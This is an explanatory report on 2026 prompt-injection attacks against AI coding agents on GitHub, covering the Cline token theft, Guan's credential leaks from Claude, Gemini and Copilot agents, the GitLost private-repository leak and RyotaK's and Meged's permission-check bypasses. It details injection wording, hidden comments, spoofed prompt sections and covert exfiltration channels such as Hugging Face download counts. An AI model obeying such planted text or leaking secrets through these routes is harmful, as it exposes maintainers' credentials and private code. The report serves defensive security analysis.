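Nobody has published proof that the thief got the token through the triage agent, but there is considerable circumstantial evidence, much of it from Bargury's investigation.

Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered an issue that a stranger had opened on Cline's real repository in the early hours of 28 January, UTC. Its title used the same trick as Khan's tests to direct the agent to a package in the stranger's fork. That package would have downloaded and run another program. About five minutes later, the stranger closed the issue and renamed it to look like a user's mistake. The same account opened and closed more issues over the next few days.

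Khan, who had kept watching Cline's pipeline after reporting the flaw, separately noticed odd failures in the nightly release workflow between 31 January and 3 February. A clean-up step had failed without producing any output, a characteristic trace of Cacheract. The anonymous email came next, and a week later someone used an npm token that the nightly workflow had held. These events and their order fit Khan's attack chain well.

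No published log shows Claude following instructions in the stranger's issue title on Cline's repository. The attacker deleted the program that the package would have fetched, and Bargury could not recover it. Khan wrote at the time that the triage workflow was the most obvious way in, but that he could not tell whether the attacker had used it. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done, but reports only that a third party used the still-active token.

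Bargury also puts the compromise of Cline's publishing credentials at the minute the stranger opened the issue, but the triage job had no publishing credentials to steal. If the attack followed Khan's chain, the theft must have happened later, during a nightly run.

It is also uncertain whether one person did all of this. A draft of Bargury's findings, preserved in a *Claude Code transcript* (2026) of his work, leaves open whether the account that filed the issue also published version 2.3.0, or whether someone else had obtained the tokens. The final report attributes both the issue and the npm release to that account with high confidence, but cites no record that connects the account to the release.

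Some later accounts express more certainty than the evidence supports. The Hacker News describes Khan's chain and says that this is exactly what happened. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" took this route. The more cautious wording seems right, because the triage agent is the most likely way in but Cline has not published the logs that might show whether the attacker used it.

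The motive is even harder to establish. Bargury believes the intruder was a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point. The day before the Cline issue, someone used the same account to test a script-injection attack on a repository that Bargury says the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. The harmless payload fits this reading. The release fits it less well, because a bug hunter with a working token would normally report it to the owner rather than use it to install software on strangers' machines.

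### Whether publication hastened the fix or the attack

Khan's public post clearly hastened the fix. Cline had left his private report unanswered for 39 days, but it removed the workflows within half an hour of the post.

The post is much less likely to have caused the theft. The stranger's issue came twelve days before the post. Anyone who learned of the flaw from the post had about 30 minutes to attack the triage agent. They would then have needed the nightly workflow to load the altered files, and Cline prevented that the same day. So the thief very probably already had the token. Publicity may have affected when they used the token, since the anonymous email arrived only a day after the post, but there is no evidence of what the sender was thinking.

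Khan's tests may have helped the attacker more than his post did. His copy of Cline's repository was public, so anyone could read its test issues from 2 January, and he confirmed to Bargury that it had stayed public until recently. The title of the stranger's issue used the same fictitious package name as Khan's tests, which is hard to explain except by copying. In an update quoted in Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, Khan also says that another actor found his material in the test repository and used it to attack Cline directly. He adds that he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository.

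Using a copy was responsible, but a private copy would probably have worked just as well, and Aikido had used one for its Gemini tests. It is uncertain how much difference this would have made, because Cline's faulty workflow file was public, Aikido had already explained why the file's settings were dangerous, and the attacker was looking for weak workflows in other projects. The attacker might have found Cline's without help, though perhaps not so soon.

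Cline's silence probably mattered more than Khan's mistake. Khan reported the flaw nearly four weeks before the stranger's issue appeared, and the repair took half an hour once someone at Cline attended to it. Willison blames the company for failing to handle the report promptly. In a letter to Khan on 11 February, Cline called its own response time "unacceptable" and assured him that the npm token no longer worked.

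## One method against the agents of Anthropic, Google and GitHub (Comment and Control, April 2026)

Cline left Khan's reports unanswered for more than five weeks, but Anthropic, Google and GitHub all replied when the security researcher Aonan Guan reported similar flaws in their agents. All three paid a bounty but changed fairly little. Guan described the attacks on 15 April 2026 in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026). He had started with Anthropic's agent, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on the other two. The name "Comment and Control" plays on "command and control", the channel through which an intruder sends orders to hijacked machines and collects stolen data; these attacks use GitHub as that channel.

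Guan used a different entry point and different wording for each agent, although VentureBeat's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* (2026) gives the impression that one text defeated all three. The attack on GitHub's agent also needed an unsuspecting maintainer. The agents share a design fault: each reads strangers' text on a machine that also holds credentials, and can then publish what it finds.

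Daelman had already described this fault in December. Guan calls his work the first public cross-vendor demonstration of the pattern. That seems fair if a demonstration means leaking a credential from each product, because Daelman had worked through a full leak only for Gemini. The attack on Copilot is the more useful addition, because GitHub had given Copilot protections meant to stop this kind of theft.

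### A pull-request title and Claude Code Security Review

Claude Code Security Review is more specialised than Claude Code Action. It checks the files changed in a pull request for flaws such as injection and exposed credentials, and posts its findings as comments, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, the guide in its repository. It is also much less common. StepSecurity's *anthropics/claude-code-security-review* lists 126 open-source projects that use it, against some 30,300 workflow files for Claude Code Action. The two counts measure different things and StepSecurity's leaves out private projects, but the gap is large.

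Guan noticed that the action put the pull request's title straight into Claude's prompt. The action also started Claude without limiting its tools and passed it all the job's environment variables, including the Anthropic API key. Anyone who could write a title and trigger the action could therefore try to direct an agent that had access to a shell and the API key.

In Guan's first test, which was harmless, the title asked Claude to run a command that reports the current user's name and to return the answer as a security finding, and Claude did so. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), an article in The Register, reports that Guan submitted this to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the technique could also take more sensitive data, and Guan showed that it could by getting Claude to return the API key and GITHUB_TOKEN.

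Both credentials appeared in a comment on the pull request. Claude returned a report and the action posted it automatically, a route that Wang and colleagues call prompt-to-script. A list of approved answers can limit the damage when the answer is a label, but a security review is much harder to check because it is free text and can legitimately quote suspicious material. The action could search each finding for the job's own credentials before posting it, but the search would catch only credentials in forms it was written to recognise.

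The credentials also appeared in the workflow's log. Guan considers the log a stealthier route because maintainers rarely read it and nothing has to appear in the pull request's conversation. Lyons adds that an attacker could hide the attack by giving the pull request an innocent title, closing it and deleting the bot's comment. Anyone can rename and close their own pull request, but deleting another account's comment normally requires write access, so an outsider probably couldn't remove the bot's comment.

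### Issue comments and Gemini CLI Action

Gemini CLI Action included an issue's title, body and comments in its prompt, after Google's own instructions. Guan and his colleagues attacked it by putting an instruction in an issue's title, then adding more forceful ones in comments. One comment, written to look like another section of the prompt and labelled as trusted, gave the agent permission to share its credentials. Gemini then posted its API key publicly on the issue.

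Google had put safety instructions in the prompt and kept the issue's text in a separate section. The attack worked because the section headings were only text, so a stranger could write another heading and the model could not reliably tell it from Google's. Daelman had exploited the same weakness with a passage written to look like part of an agent configuration file.

Guan reports stealing only the API key, while Daelman also obtained a GITHUB_TOKEN. Guan needed several comments, which suggests that the agent did not comply at once. He does not say how many attempts failed or which version of the model he tested, so it is unclear how persistent an attacker would have to be. An attacker who fails can usually comment again, but a maintainer can easily notice a string of strange comments on one issue.

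### A hidden comment and GitHub's Copilot agent

Copilot's coding agent starts only when someone at the project assigns it an issue, so the attacker has to write an issue that a maintainer is willing to assign to it.

Guan put a short debugging request in the visible part of an issue and the real instructions in an HTML comment, which browsers do not display. A maintainer reading the issue would have seen only the request. Once assigned to the issue, Copilot followed the hidden instructions, collected data from the machine it was running on, and put it in a file in its pull request. The file contained four credentials: GITHUB_TOKEN, a token for Copilot's API, a personal access token, and a single-use value belonging to the job.

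GitHub had added three protections around the agent, on top of whatever resistance the model and its prompt provided:

- Environment filtering removed sensitive variables from the shell in which the agent ran commands.
- Secret scanning checked the agent's changes for credentials before they left the machine.
- A network firewall limited the addresses the machine could contact.

The three protections each worked roughly as designed, but none stopped the theft. The filter covered the shell, but the agent could still get the credentials from other programs on the same machine. The scanner did not recognise the credentials in the file that Copilot produced. The firewall let the file through because Copilot delivers all its work to GitHub.

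The credentials became readable as soon as Copilot opened the pull request, so a maintainer's review would have come too late to protect them. Refusing to merge the pull request would have protected the code, but the attacker could already have downloaded the file. Trail of Bits' backdoor, by contrast, did no harm until a maintainer accepted it.

Requiring a maintainer to assign the issue is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds. It stops an attacker from triggering the agent at will, and maintainers who ignore strangers' issues or write a new issue in their own words are safe from this method. But assigning a plausible report to Copilot is the normal use of the product. Guan's instructions were in the issue from the start, where the maintainer could not see them, so he did not need adnanthekhan's earlier trick of editing an issue just after its assignment and restoring the original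 wording within seconds.

GitHub's documentation conflicts with this part of Guan's account. GitHub states that it filters out hidden characters, such as text in HTML comments, before they reach the agent. In August 2025, Trail of Bits also found that HTML comments did not reach Copilot, though text hidden by other means did. But in Guan's demonstration, Copilot did something that was not in the visible request, so the hidden comment evidently got through. The filter may have missed one of the ways an issue reaches the agent, or it may have temporarily stopped working. Either would help explain why GitHub could not reproduce the attack at first.

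Guan does not show what an attacker could have done with the four credentials or how long each would have stayed valid, both of which affect the potential harm. In its bounty rules for the coding agent, GitHub asks researchers to show the agent reaching something outside its assigned repository. Reading credentials on the agent's own machine meets that test only if one of them gives access to something outside the repository. A maintainer has reason to be more concerned, since a token that works only on their repository can still do damage there.

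### Why blocking outside connections is not enough

Stopping a machine from contacting unknown addresses, a common precaution against data theft, achieves little here because the instruction and the stolen data both travel through GitHub. The attacker can collect the data with a web browser.

A firewall filters connections mainly by destination. An agent that reviews pull requests has to read them and post its findings on GitHub, so the firewall must permit traffic to GitHub. It then lets through a comment containing an API key just as it does a comment about a bug. Blocking other addresses is still worthwhile, because it stops the agent from sending data elsewhere or fetching an attacker's tools from another site.

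The channel works only if the attacker can read the resulting comment or pull request. Anyone can do so on a public repository, but on a private one only people who already have access can.

Guan recommends giving an agent, like a new employee, only the tools and credentials its task requires. He prefers listing permitted tools to listing forbidden ones, because a general shell offers many ways to read the same information and a vendor is unlikely to think of them all. VentureBeat claims that removing the shell would have blocked the whole attack on Claude, which is probably true of the attack as Guan ran it. But Gemini's triage agent leaked its keys with four permitted commands, and Elad Meged of Novee Security later reported, in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), a way to recover secrets from Claude Code Action that still worked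 after every earlier fix.

His argument that an agent's need for secrets directly conflicts with its need to read strangers' text is less convincing. Only the program that contacts the model provider needs the API key, and that program could run on a separate machine or send its requests through a small service that adds the key. GitHub's environment filter was based on a similar idea, but GitHub left the filtered shell on the same machine as the programs with the credentials. Separating them properly takes more engineering than adding a line to a workflow file, which may be why few projects do it, but the agent would be just as useful as a reviewer.

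### When a stranger can actually reach the secrets

Lyons quotes Guan as saying that simply opening a pull request or filing an issue can trigger an agent. But the sample workflow in Anthropic's guide uses the pull_request trigger, and GitHub withholds secrets from workflows that this trigger starts for pull requests from forks. Without the API key, the action cannot call Claude, so a stranger cannot attack the agent by opening a pull request on a public repository set up this way.

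Guan acknowledges this rule but points out that some repositories do give secrets to such runs, for instance by using pull_request_target. He does not estimate how many. VentureBeat claims that most AI agent integrations require pull_request_target to get their secrets, but Anthropic's sample contradicts this for this product.

VentureBeat lists collaborators among those who could carry out the attack, and their pull requests from the project's own branches do receive secrets. But under the pull_request trigger, a collaborator can also edit the workflow file on that branch to print the secrets directly. Prompt injection would be less conspicuous, but it usually wouldn't give a dishonest collaborator any new access.

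The projects most exposed to the attack on Claude are therefore those that deliberately set up the action to review strangers' code. Their choice is understandable, because a security review is most useful on strangers' code. GitHub's planned block on pull_request_target will make this harder to set up by accident.

The attack on Gemini CLI Action is the most practical of the three for an outsider because its precondition is the easiest to meet. Issues and comments start the workflow with access to its secrets, so a stranger can attack the action unless whoever wrote the workflow has added a check. Guan obtained the least from this attack, however.

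What an attacker could gain also depends on the secrets in the runner's environment. Guan correctly says the method can expose any of them, including ones unrelated to AI. Anthropic's sample workflow passes the action only the API key, and the job's GITHUB_TOKEN can read code and write to pull requests but cannot change the code. An attacker who defeated that setup could run up charges on the project's Anthropic account and post misleading reviews. A project that ran the same action in a job with cloud or publishing credentials would risk far more.

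The three attacks are also supported by different kinds of evidence. Guan published a demonstration repository for the attack on Claude, so it counts as a test on a private copy, with settings he chose. The Copilot result is closer to a demonstration on a live service, because GitHub runs the agent, chose its protections and issued the credentials it leaked. Guan reports no theft from anyone's real project. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* refers to vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, but describes no such attack on these three agents.

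### What Anthropic paid, blocked and documented

According to Lyons, in November 2025 Anthropic raised the flaw's CVSS rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, in the critical range, and paid Guan $100. VentureBeat calls the sum notably low for that rating and notes that Anthropic's bounty programme treats flaws in agent tools separately from flaws in model safety. The rating is defensible as a measure of how serious the theft is where it works, but it does not show how many repositories are vulnerable.

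Anthropic's only code change was to forbid the command that Guan had used to find the credentials. Guan argues that other commands would give the same result, though SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix. His reasoning is sound, because Claude still had a general shell and could still access the credentials.

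Anthropic responded mainly by warning in its guide that the action is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that maintainers should use it only on pull requests they trust. The guide also recommends a GitHub setting that makes every outside contributor's run wait for a maintainer's approval.

Maintainers who follow the warning are safe from the attack by strangers, and stating a limit plainly is better than implying a protection the vendor cannot provide. But the approval setting helps less than it seems to, because it belongs to the pull_request trigger, which already withholds secrets from strangers' runs on public repositories. Maintainers who have switched to pull_request_target are exposed and should not count on the setting. An attentive maintainer would probably have noticed the instruction in Guan's title before approving the run, but text buried in a long change would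 be harder to find.

The warning is also easy to miss. Anthropic's customer page *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code* recommends setting up the action for all repositories that contain production code. It says that automated reviews should not replace human ones, but it doesn't mention prompt injection or trusted pull requests. A maintainer would have to follow its directions to the separate installation guide to learn that Anthropic considers the product unsuitable for strangers' code.

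VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes the model's tests and risks, also states that the action is not hardened. Guan reported the flaw in October 2025, months before Anthropic released the model, so the card recorded a weakness that Anthropic already knew about. This order of events does not support VentureBeat's headline, which credits the card with predicting the attack.

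### What Google and GitHub paid and changed

Google accepted the report on Gemini CLI Action, paid $1,337 and credited Guan, Liu, Neil Fendley, Senapati Diwangkara and Yinzhi Cao. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's fix consisted of new instructions in the system prompt. The agent's tools stayed the same.

Guan's comments overrode a prompt that already contained safety instructions. Adding more instructions is easy for maintainers and may make the attack harder, but it has the same basic weakness, because it still relies on the model to follow the prompt instead of an attacker's text.

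GitHub was the most reluctant of the three. It first closed the Copilot report, telling Guan that it had been unable to reproduce the behaviour and that this was "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk". GitHub seems to use this wording routinely. PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware* quotes the same phrase from GitHub's reply to a report on a different Copilot product, although in that case GitHub had confirmed the findings.

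Guan objected. In the code of Copilot's agent he had found the environment filter, with its list of variables to remove, and he argued that GitHub would not have built it unless it meant to keep those credentials from the agent. This is a good argument, because GitHub had written code for that purpose and the code had failed. Declining to fix the problem would have been reasonable if GitHub had never promised to prevent it.

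GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It then called the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation" and thanked Guan for prompting internal discussions. (Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* places the quoted phrase in GitHub's first reply, but in Guan's account it came with the payment.) This description is more candid than GitHub's first, because it concedes that the credentials were exposed and that GitHub's design of the agent's environment was the cause.

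VentureBeat reports that all three vendors quietly patched the flaws. The GitHub reply that Guan quotes does not confirm a patch; in it, the company said it was exploring ways to restrict the exposure further. Techzine notes that GitHub's March plans for its wider CI/CD service include secrets with a narrower scope and a firewall for outgoing connections. The narrower secrets would limit what a hijacked agent could steal, but the firewall would not stop this kind of leak if it had to let the agent send its work to GitHub, as Copilot's does.

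None of the three vendors had issued a CVE or a public advisory when Guan published. He told Lyons that he knew of users whose workflows were pinned to a vulnerable version and who might never learn they needed to change it.

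## Private code leaked through GitHub Agentic Workflows (GitLost, July 2026)

*GitLost* (Levi, 6 July 2026) describes how researchers at Noma Security got the agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows to publish a file from a private repository. Guan had got credentials out of all three agents he attacked because each ran on a machine that held them. Agentic Workflows, a newer product, keeps credentials out of the agent's reach, but the Noma attack only required the agent to read the file and post a comment.

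### How Agentic Workflows differ from an ordinary workflow with an agent

Maintainers add Claude Code Action or Gemini CLI Action as a step in an ordinary workflow, where the agent may have the same access as the other steps. GitHub argues that this often gives agents more permission than the task requires.

In Agentic Workflows, the maintainer writes a text file in two parts. The first contains settings, such as which event starts a run, what the agent may read and which changes it may propose. The second contains instructions in ordinary English, such as to write a daily report on the project's activity. A GitHub tool converts the file into a standard GitHub Actions workflow with built-in protections. Maintainers can choose Copilot, Claude, Codex or Gemini as the agent, so the main difference from an ordinary workflow is the settings and protections around it.

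GitHub began previewing Agentic Workflows in February 2026 and opened a public preview on 11 June (GitHub, 2026). According to the documentation, the product may still change. KDnuggets' *Getting Started with GitHub Agentic Workflows* still described it as a public preview in August.

### The protections GitHub built in

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) starts from the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't and will abuse the channels it is allowed to use.

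The agent therefore runs in a container, an isolated environment on the runner, and a firewall limits its internet access. When the agent contacts the model provider, a separate program adds the API key. Another program, called a gateway, holds the credential for GitHub's MCP server and forwards the agent's requests. The agent can use both services without seeing either credential. GitHub's Copilot agent lacked roughly this separation when Guan attacked it.

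The agent also can't change the repository directly. It has read-only permissions by default, and it proposes changes, which GitHub calls safe outputs. After the agent finishes, other jobs check the proposals and carry them out. The maintainer decides which kinds of change to allow and how many, such as at most three pull requests per run. These jobs also remove credentials and unwanted links from the text. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a further scan for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code.

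Another protection, integrity filtering, restricts whose text the agent can read through its GitHub tools. On public repositories, the default minimum level is "approved", which, according to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, covers content from a repository's owners, members and collaborators. A stranger's issue would normally fall below that level. A project that wants its agent to sort strangers' bug reports has to lower the level, which also lets in any instructions in those reports.

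### From a public issue to a private file

Noma's researchers used a public repository and a private one under the same account. They set up an agentic workflow in the public repository. When someone assigned an issue, the workflow read its title and body and posted a comment in reply. mcp.directory's *GitLost*, a guide that examines the test's workflow files, identifies the workflow's model as Claude Opus 4.6.

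The workflow file let the agent read the repository's code, issues and pull requests, and the only change it could propose was a comment. These permissions weren't enough for the attack because, according to GitHub's guide to tokens, GITHUB_TOKEN cannot access other repositories. The researchers had to supply a personal access token, a longer-lived credential that a user creates, with permission to read the private repository.

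They then filed an issue that looked like a note from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting. In it, they made a small design request and asked for the public repository's README, then the private repository's. The workflow started once the issue had an assignee. The agent treated the requests as part of its task, fetched both files and posted their contents in a public comment.

The private README contained only the repository's name and a three-word description, so the leak was harmless and exposed no source code. The test still establishes a route to private code, because the same token could presumably have fetched other files. It is weaker evidence of whether the model would also have disclosed an obviously sensitive file.

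### Whether any stranger could do it

Levi's claim that an attacker needed no access or credentials and could just open an issue and wait is a little too strong, since opening an issue takes a GitHub account. The workflow also didn't start until someone assigned the issue, which an outsider normally can't do. Levi says an automation assigned it, while mcp.directory says the researchers did. Levi adds that the attack also worked with other triggers. If a workflow starts as soon as someone opens an issue, nobody needs to assign it.

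The integrity filter is a more serious obstacle. At its default level, the agent's GitHub tools should withhold a stranger's issue. If the researchers filed the issue from an account with rights in their own repository, the filter would have treated it as trusted, and the test would not show that a stranger's text gets through. The configuration that mcp.directory reproduces doesn't show the filter's level, which is set when the workflow runs. A project that has lowered the level to serve outside users would be exposed regardless of which account the researchers used.

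Much of the coverage focused on a single word. The researchers tried several variations of the issue, and Levi reports that adding one ordinary linking word led the model to reframe its answer instead of refusing. mcp.directory takes this to mean that the word defeated the threat-detection scan, but Levi's mention of a refusal is at least as consistent with the word affecting the agent's own model. It is also uncertain how much the word mattered, because models can respond differently to the same text and Levi links to only one issue and one workflow run. A fair test would run the issue many times both with and without the word.

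### Why read-only access can still expose private code

An agent with read-only access cannot damage a repository, but it can leak private code. A private repository stays private only because GitHub checks who is requesting its contents. Noma's agent passed that check with the owner's token and then publicly answered a request in an issue written by someone else, which in effect gave that person the agent's read access.

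GitHub's protections did little to prevent this. The gateway hid the token from the agent but still used it to fetch the file. As in Guan's attack on Copilot, the firewall didn't help because all the traffic went through GitHub. The agent stayed within the maintainer's limit of one comment, and the README contained no credentials for a filter to remove. mcp.directory points out that one set of rules controlled which repositories the agent could read and another controlled what kinds of action it could take, but neither checked whether the comment contained text from a private repository.

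Removing the agent's command shell, a sensible precaution after the Cline case, would not have prevented this leak. Unlike a stolen key, which an owner can replace, code cannot be made secret again once someone has copied it. GitHub logs the agent's tool calls, which should help an owner work out what leaked, but only after the comment has appeared.

In 2025, Invariant Labs used a public issue to extract private data, but the attack required a user to ask the agent to look at the issues. In Agentic Workflows, an event in the repository can start the same sequence with nobody watching.

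The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports the researchers' view that no code change can fix the flaw. That view is reasonable for prompt injection in general, but this leak is easier to prevent. GitHub could forbid any run that has read a private repository from posting in a public one. It knows which repositories are private and where each comment is going, so it could enforce the rule without judging the text. Searching comments for copied passages would be weaker, because the agent could paraphrase.

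Such a rule would also block some useful work, like consulting private code to answer a public bug report. A project could require a maintainer's approval in those cases. In March, four months before Noma published, GitHub had promised controls based on whether a repository is public or private. Its developers have since worked on a setting for flows from private to public repositories.

### A product flaw or an over-broad permission

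Several developers objected to Noma's account in comments on the test issue, arguing that the researchers had manually created a token with access to a private repository and given it to an agent that answered public questions. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that agents cannot read other private repositories by default. One of the developers also quoted GitHub's advice to limit access to the repositories a workflow needs. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) also describes the agent as misconfigured in its headline.

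A Hacker News commenter, quoted by mcp.directory, made a good comparison between the set-up and running the public's pull requests in a job that has secrets. GitHub has long treated that practice, known as a "pwn request", as a mistake in the project's workflow, and it would be odd to call the same mistake a GitHub vulnerability just because the job contains a model.

The site mcp.directory argues that Noma had to use a broadly scoped token to show what an attacker could do with one, and that the practical question is how many organisations use one too. It guesses that some do, because a single token is more convenient than one per repository, but it has no count.

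GitHub's design also makes the choice easier to get wrong. Maintainers can restrict the agent's GitHub tools to the current repository or a named list of repositories. Without that restriction, the tools can read everything the token gives access to, according to GitHub's documentation from before the disclosure. GitHub also lets maintainers store a broader token under a special name that the product picks up automatically, so the workflow file need not mention it. The settings that mcp.directory reproduces from Noma's workflow don't mention a token, so a colleague reviewing them would have seen only read access to a public repository.

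GitHub promotes using Agentic Workflows across repositories. Its announcement of the public preview quotes an executive at the car retailer Carvana who praises the product for handling changes that span multiple repositories. GitHub should therefore expect customers to grant the access this use requires.

The developers are right about the immediate cause, because the attack fails without the extra token. The words "Critical Vulnerability" in the title of SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* therefore suggest a wider danger than Noma demonstrated. (The article also repeats Levi's wording that Noma "discovered" a workflow with these settings, which could suggest that it belonged to a customer. It was in Noma's test repository.) But GitHub designed the product assuming that agents would misuse permitted channels, and posting a private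 file in a permitted comment is a clear example of that. GitLost seems best described as a customer's mistake that the product should have caught.

### GitHub's response and what users can do

Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing and proposed a documentation note warning customers about sharing credentials between repositories. The Next Web reported on 8 July that GitHub had not added the note and had not answered questions from The Register. Kiteworks, in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, and Forkast later reported that GitHub had updated its documentation after the disclosure, though Forkast found no CVE, security advisory or public statement. GitHub most likely made the change later in July. According to Kiteworks, Noma believes the design flaw remains.

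In June, before Noma published, GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced that workflows could run on the built-in GITHUB_TOKEN instead. This separate change may reduce the number of powerful tokens that customers keep, but it doesn't close the route Noma used, because an agent that reads other private repositories still needs an additional credential.

Noma's advice to organisations, as listed by SecurityWeek, includes giving agents the minimum permissions, restricting what they can post publicly and sanitising users' text before the agent reads it. Limiting the token's access is the most dependable of these measures, because an agent cannot leak a repository it cannot read, even if it follows malicious instructions in an issue. Where a public-facing agent needs private code, mcp.directory recommends that a person approve its comments before they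 appear. It also suggests an alert whenever an agent reads a repository other than the one that started the run. Such alerts would take little effort to check in a project whose agent should never read other repositories, but would be of little use where the agent does so every day.

Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, wrote on 7 September that nobody had reported a CVE or a confirmed attack outside research. The lack of reported attacks is mildly reassuring because leaked text would appear in a public comment where anyone could find it, though an outsider might not be able to tell that the text was supposed to be private.

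## Faults in the permission checks and restrictions around the agents (June to August 2026)

In the GitLost test, GitHub's protections mostly worked as designed, and no rule forbade the leak. In three other cases, a rule existed but the code meant to enforce it failed. Claude Code Action let strangers past its check for write access. Claude Code let an agent contact a website without the usual approval. Gemini CLI could run a stranger's commands before starting the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. The main technical accounts and CVE records appeared between June and August 2026, although Google had published an advisory on the Gemini fault in April.

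### How any GitHub App could pass Anthropic's check

A GitHub App is a program with its own identity on GitHub. A project's administrators can install one for a particular job and grant it only the permissions that job needs. Claude Code Action relies on a GitHub App that, by default, lets the agent read and change a project's code, issues, pull requests, discussions and workflow files.

Anthropic built the check for write access because an outsider whose text reached the agent might trick it into misusing these powers. By default, the action runs only for people who could already change the repository. But if an App had triggered the run, the check approved it without looking up the App's permissions.

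*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) shows why this was a mistake. An App, like any user, can open issues and pull requests in any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it. An outsider could therefore create an App, install it on their own repository and have it open an issue in the target project, and Anthropic's check would let the run go ahead. RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security, concedes that the exception looks reasonable, since administrators normally choose which Apps to install.

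The action has two modes. In tag mode, Claude responds when someone mentions it in an issue or comment. In agent mode, it carries out a prompt that the maintainers wrote in advance. Tag mode had a second check that the account belonged to a person, and this blocked the App. According to a comment in Anthropic's code, that check was meant to stop bots from triggering each other in a loop, so it may have protected tag mode by luck. The bypass on its own worked only against agent-mode workflows that ran on an event an outsider could cause, so RyotaK's claim that the flaw could compromise any repository that used the action is too broad.

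### From an issue to control of the repository

Once past the check, the attacker still had to get the model to follow their instructions. RyotaK did this with an issue description that resembled an error message. Claude interpreted it as a failure to read the issue and tried to recover by following the instructions in the text. It read the runner's environment variables and copied them into the issue, where the attacker could see them.

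The two most valuable of those variables let a job request an identity token from GitHub. This token is a signed statement of which workflow is running and in which repository. Claude Code Action sends it to Anthropic's server and receives a Claude App token in return. An attacker with the two variables could make the same exchange and get a token with permission to change the project's code and workflows.

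In the default workflow that RyotaK reproduces, GITHUB_TOKEN can only read the code, issues and pull requests. But the job can also request identity tokens, and a hijacked agent could use that permission to get a token with write access. Because the permission sounds harmless, a maintainer reading the file would probably conclude that a hijacked agent could do little damage.

Anthropic ran a similar agent-mode workflow in Claude Code Action's own repository. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, an attacker could have put malicious code into the action and reached the projects that use it. RyotaK says every such project would have been compromised, although those that had pinned the action to an earlier commit would have been safe until they updated. Many workflows, including Anthropic's own examples, load the current release of version 1 instead.

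RyotaK tested the vulnerability as well as reading the code. He shows an issue that Claude had filled with the runner's environment variables, and a test commit (a recorded change to a repository) that he made using the vulnerability. He does not say in the text which repository received the commit, and he presents the spread to other projects as a scenario. His evidence for the theft and the write access is strong, and the rest is a reasonable inference.

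### The open setting in Anthropic's own example

RyotaK's worked example used the issue-triage workflow in the Claude Code repository. It did not need the App trick, because Anthropic had switched off that workflow's write-access check so that the agent could answer everyone. Daelman had called this setting extremely dangerous, and Cline had used it too.

Anthropic's documentation also calls the setting risky and says to use it only with very limited permissions, such as in a workflow that labels issues. RyotaK argues that even this is unsafe, because permission to write to issues includes permission to edit or delete other people's. The agent also needs an Anthropic API key, which attackers would want to steal. By default, the action posted a summary of Claude's work on a public page, so an attacker could collect secrets there even if the agent had no tool for posting comments. Anthropic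 had included the setting in its sample triage workflow, and many projects got it from there.

He also worked out how an attacker could use such a workflow to reach one that still had the check. The attacker would steal a token that can edit issues, wait for a trusted user to open an issue mentioning Claude, and change the text before Claude read it. The write-access check would pass because it covered who had started the run, not who had written the text. adnanthekhan had used the same weakness against Copilot.

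RyotaK reported the App bypass on 12 January, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January by adding tag mode's check for a human user to agent mode. He reported the problems with the open setting the next day, and Anthropic repaired them in several rounds between February and April as he found ways around the earlier fixes. It turned off the public summary by default, made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger, and removed secrets from the environment of programs that Claude starts.

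One of these repairs restricted a command for viewing an issue. The command also accepted a full web address, so an agent could send a secret to an attacker's server by putting it in the address, while appearing only to read something. Anthropic now runs the command through a small script that accepts only an issue number.

All the fixes are in version 1.0.94 of the action. A project that last updated the action in late January would have the fix for the App bypass but not the later ones. Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 and paid RyotaK $3,800, plus a $1,000 bonus for the bypasses.

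He still recommends against opening the action to everyone, even with few permissions. He says he has reported around 50 separate ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands. The count is his own, but it is a good reason not to assume that version 1.0.94 fully solved the problem.

### Leaking a key through an approved website

Elad Meged of Novee Security found the second fault. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that it was the last of three faults Meged found, each after Anthropic had patched the one before.

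Anthropic put each of Claude's commands through 23 checks for signs of injection. Meged found a Git option that the checks treated as harmless text but that Git, the program that records changes to code, interpreted as the name of a program to run. After Anthropic removed the agent's shell access, Meged got secrets out with reading commands that Claude Code approved automatically, and then through the public download counts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

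The last of these, CVE-2026-54316, affected Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages, which normally needs permission before it visits a new address. According to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official CVE record, the addresses Anthropic had approved in advance included Hugging Face's entire domain, where an attacker could publish pages. Requests to the site also bypassed the list of permitted tools, so a maintainer would not have blocked them by limiting the agent's tools.

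An agent could leak an API key by downloading files from Hugging Face, without sending the attacker a message. Hugging Face adds one to a model's public download count when someone requests certain of its files. The attacker could publish several models, each standing for a different character, and see which count rose after the agent followed the attacker's instructions. Repeating this would reveal the key one character at a time, which is feasible because API keys are short.

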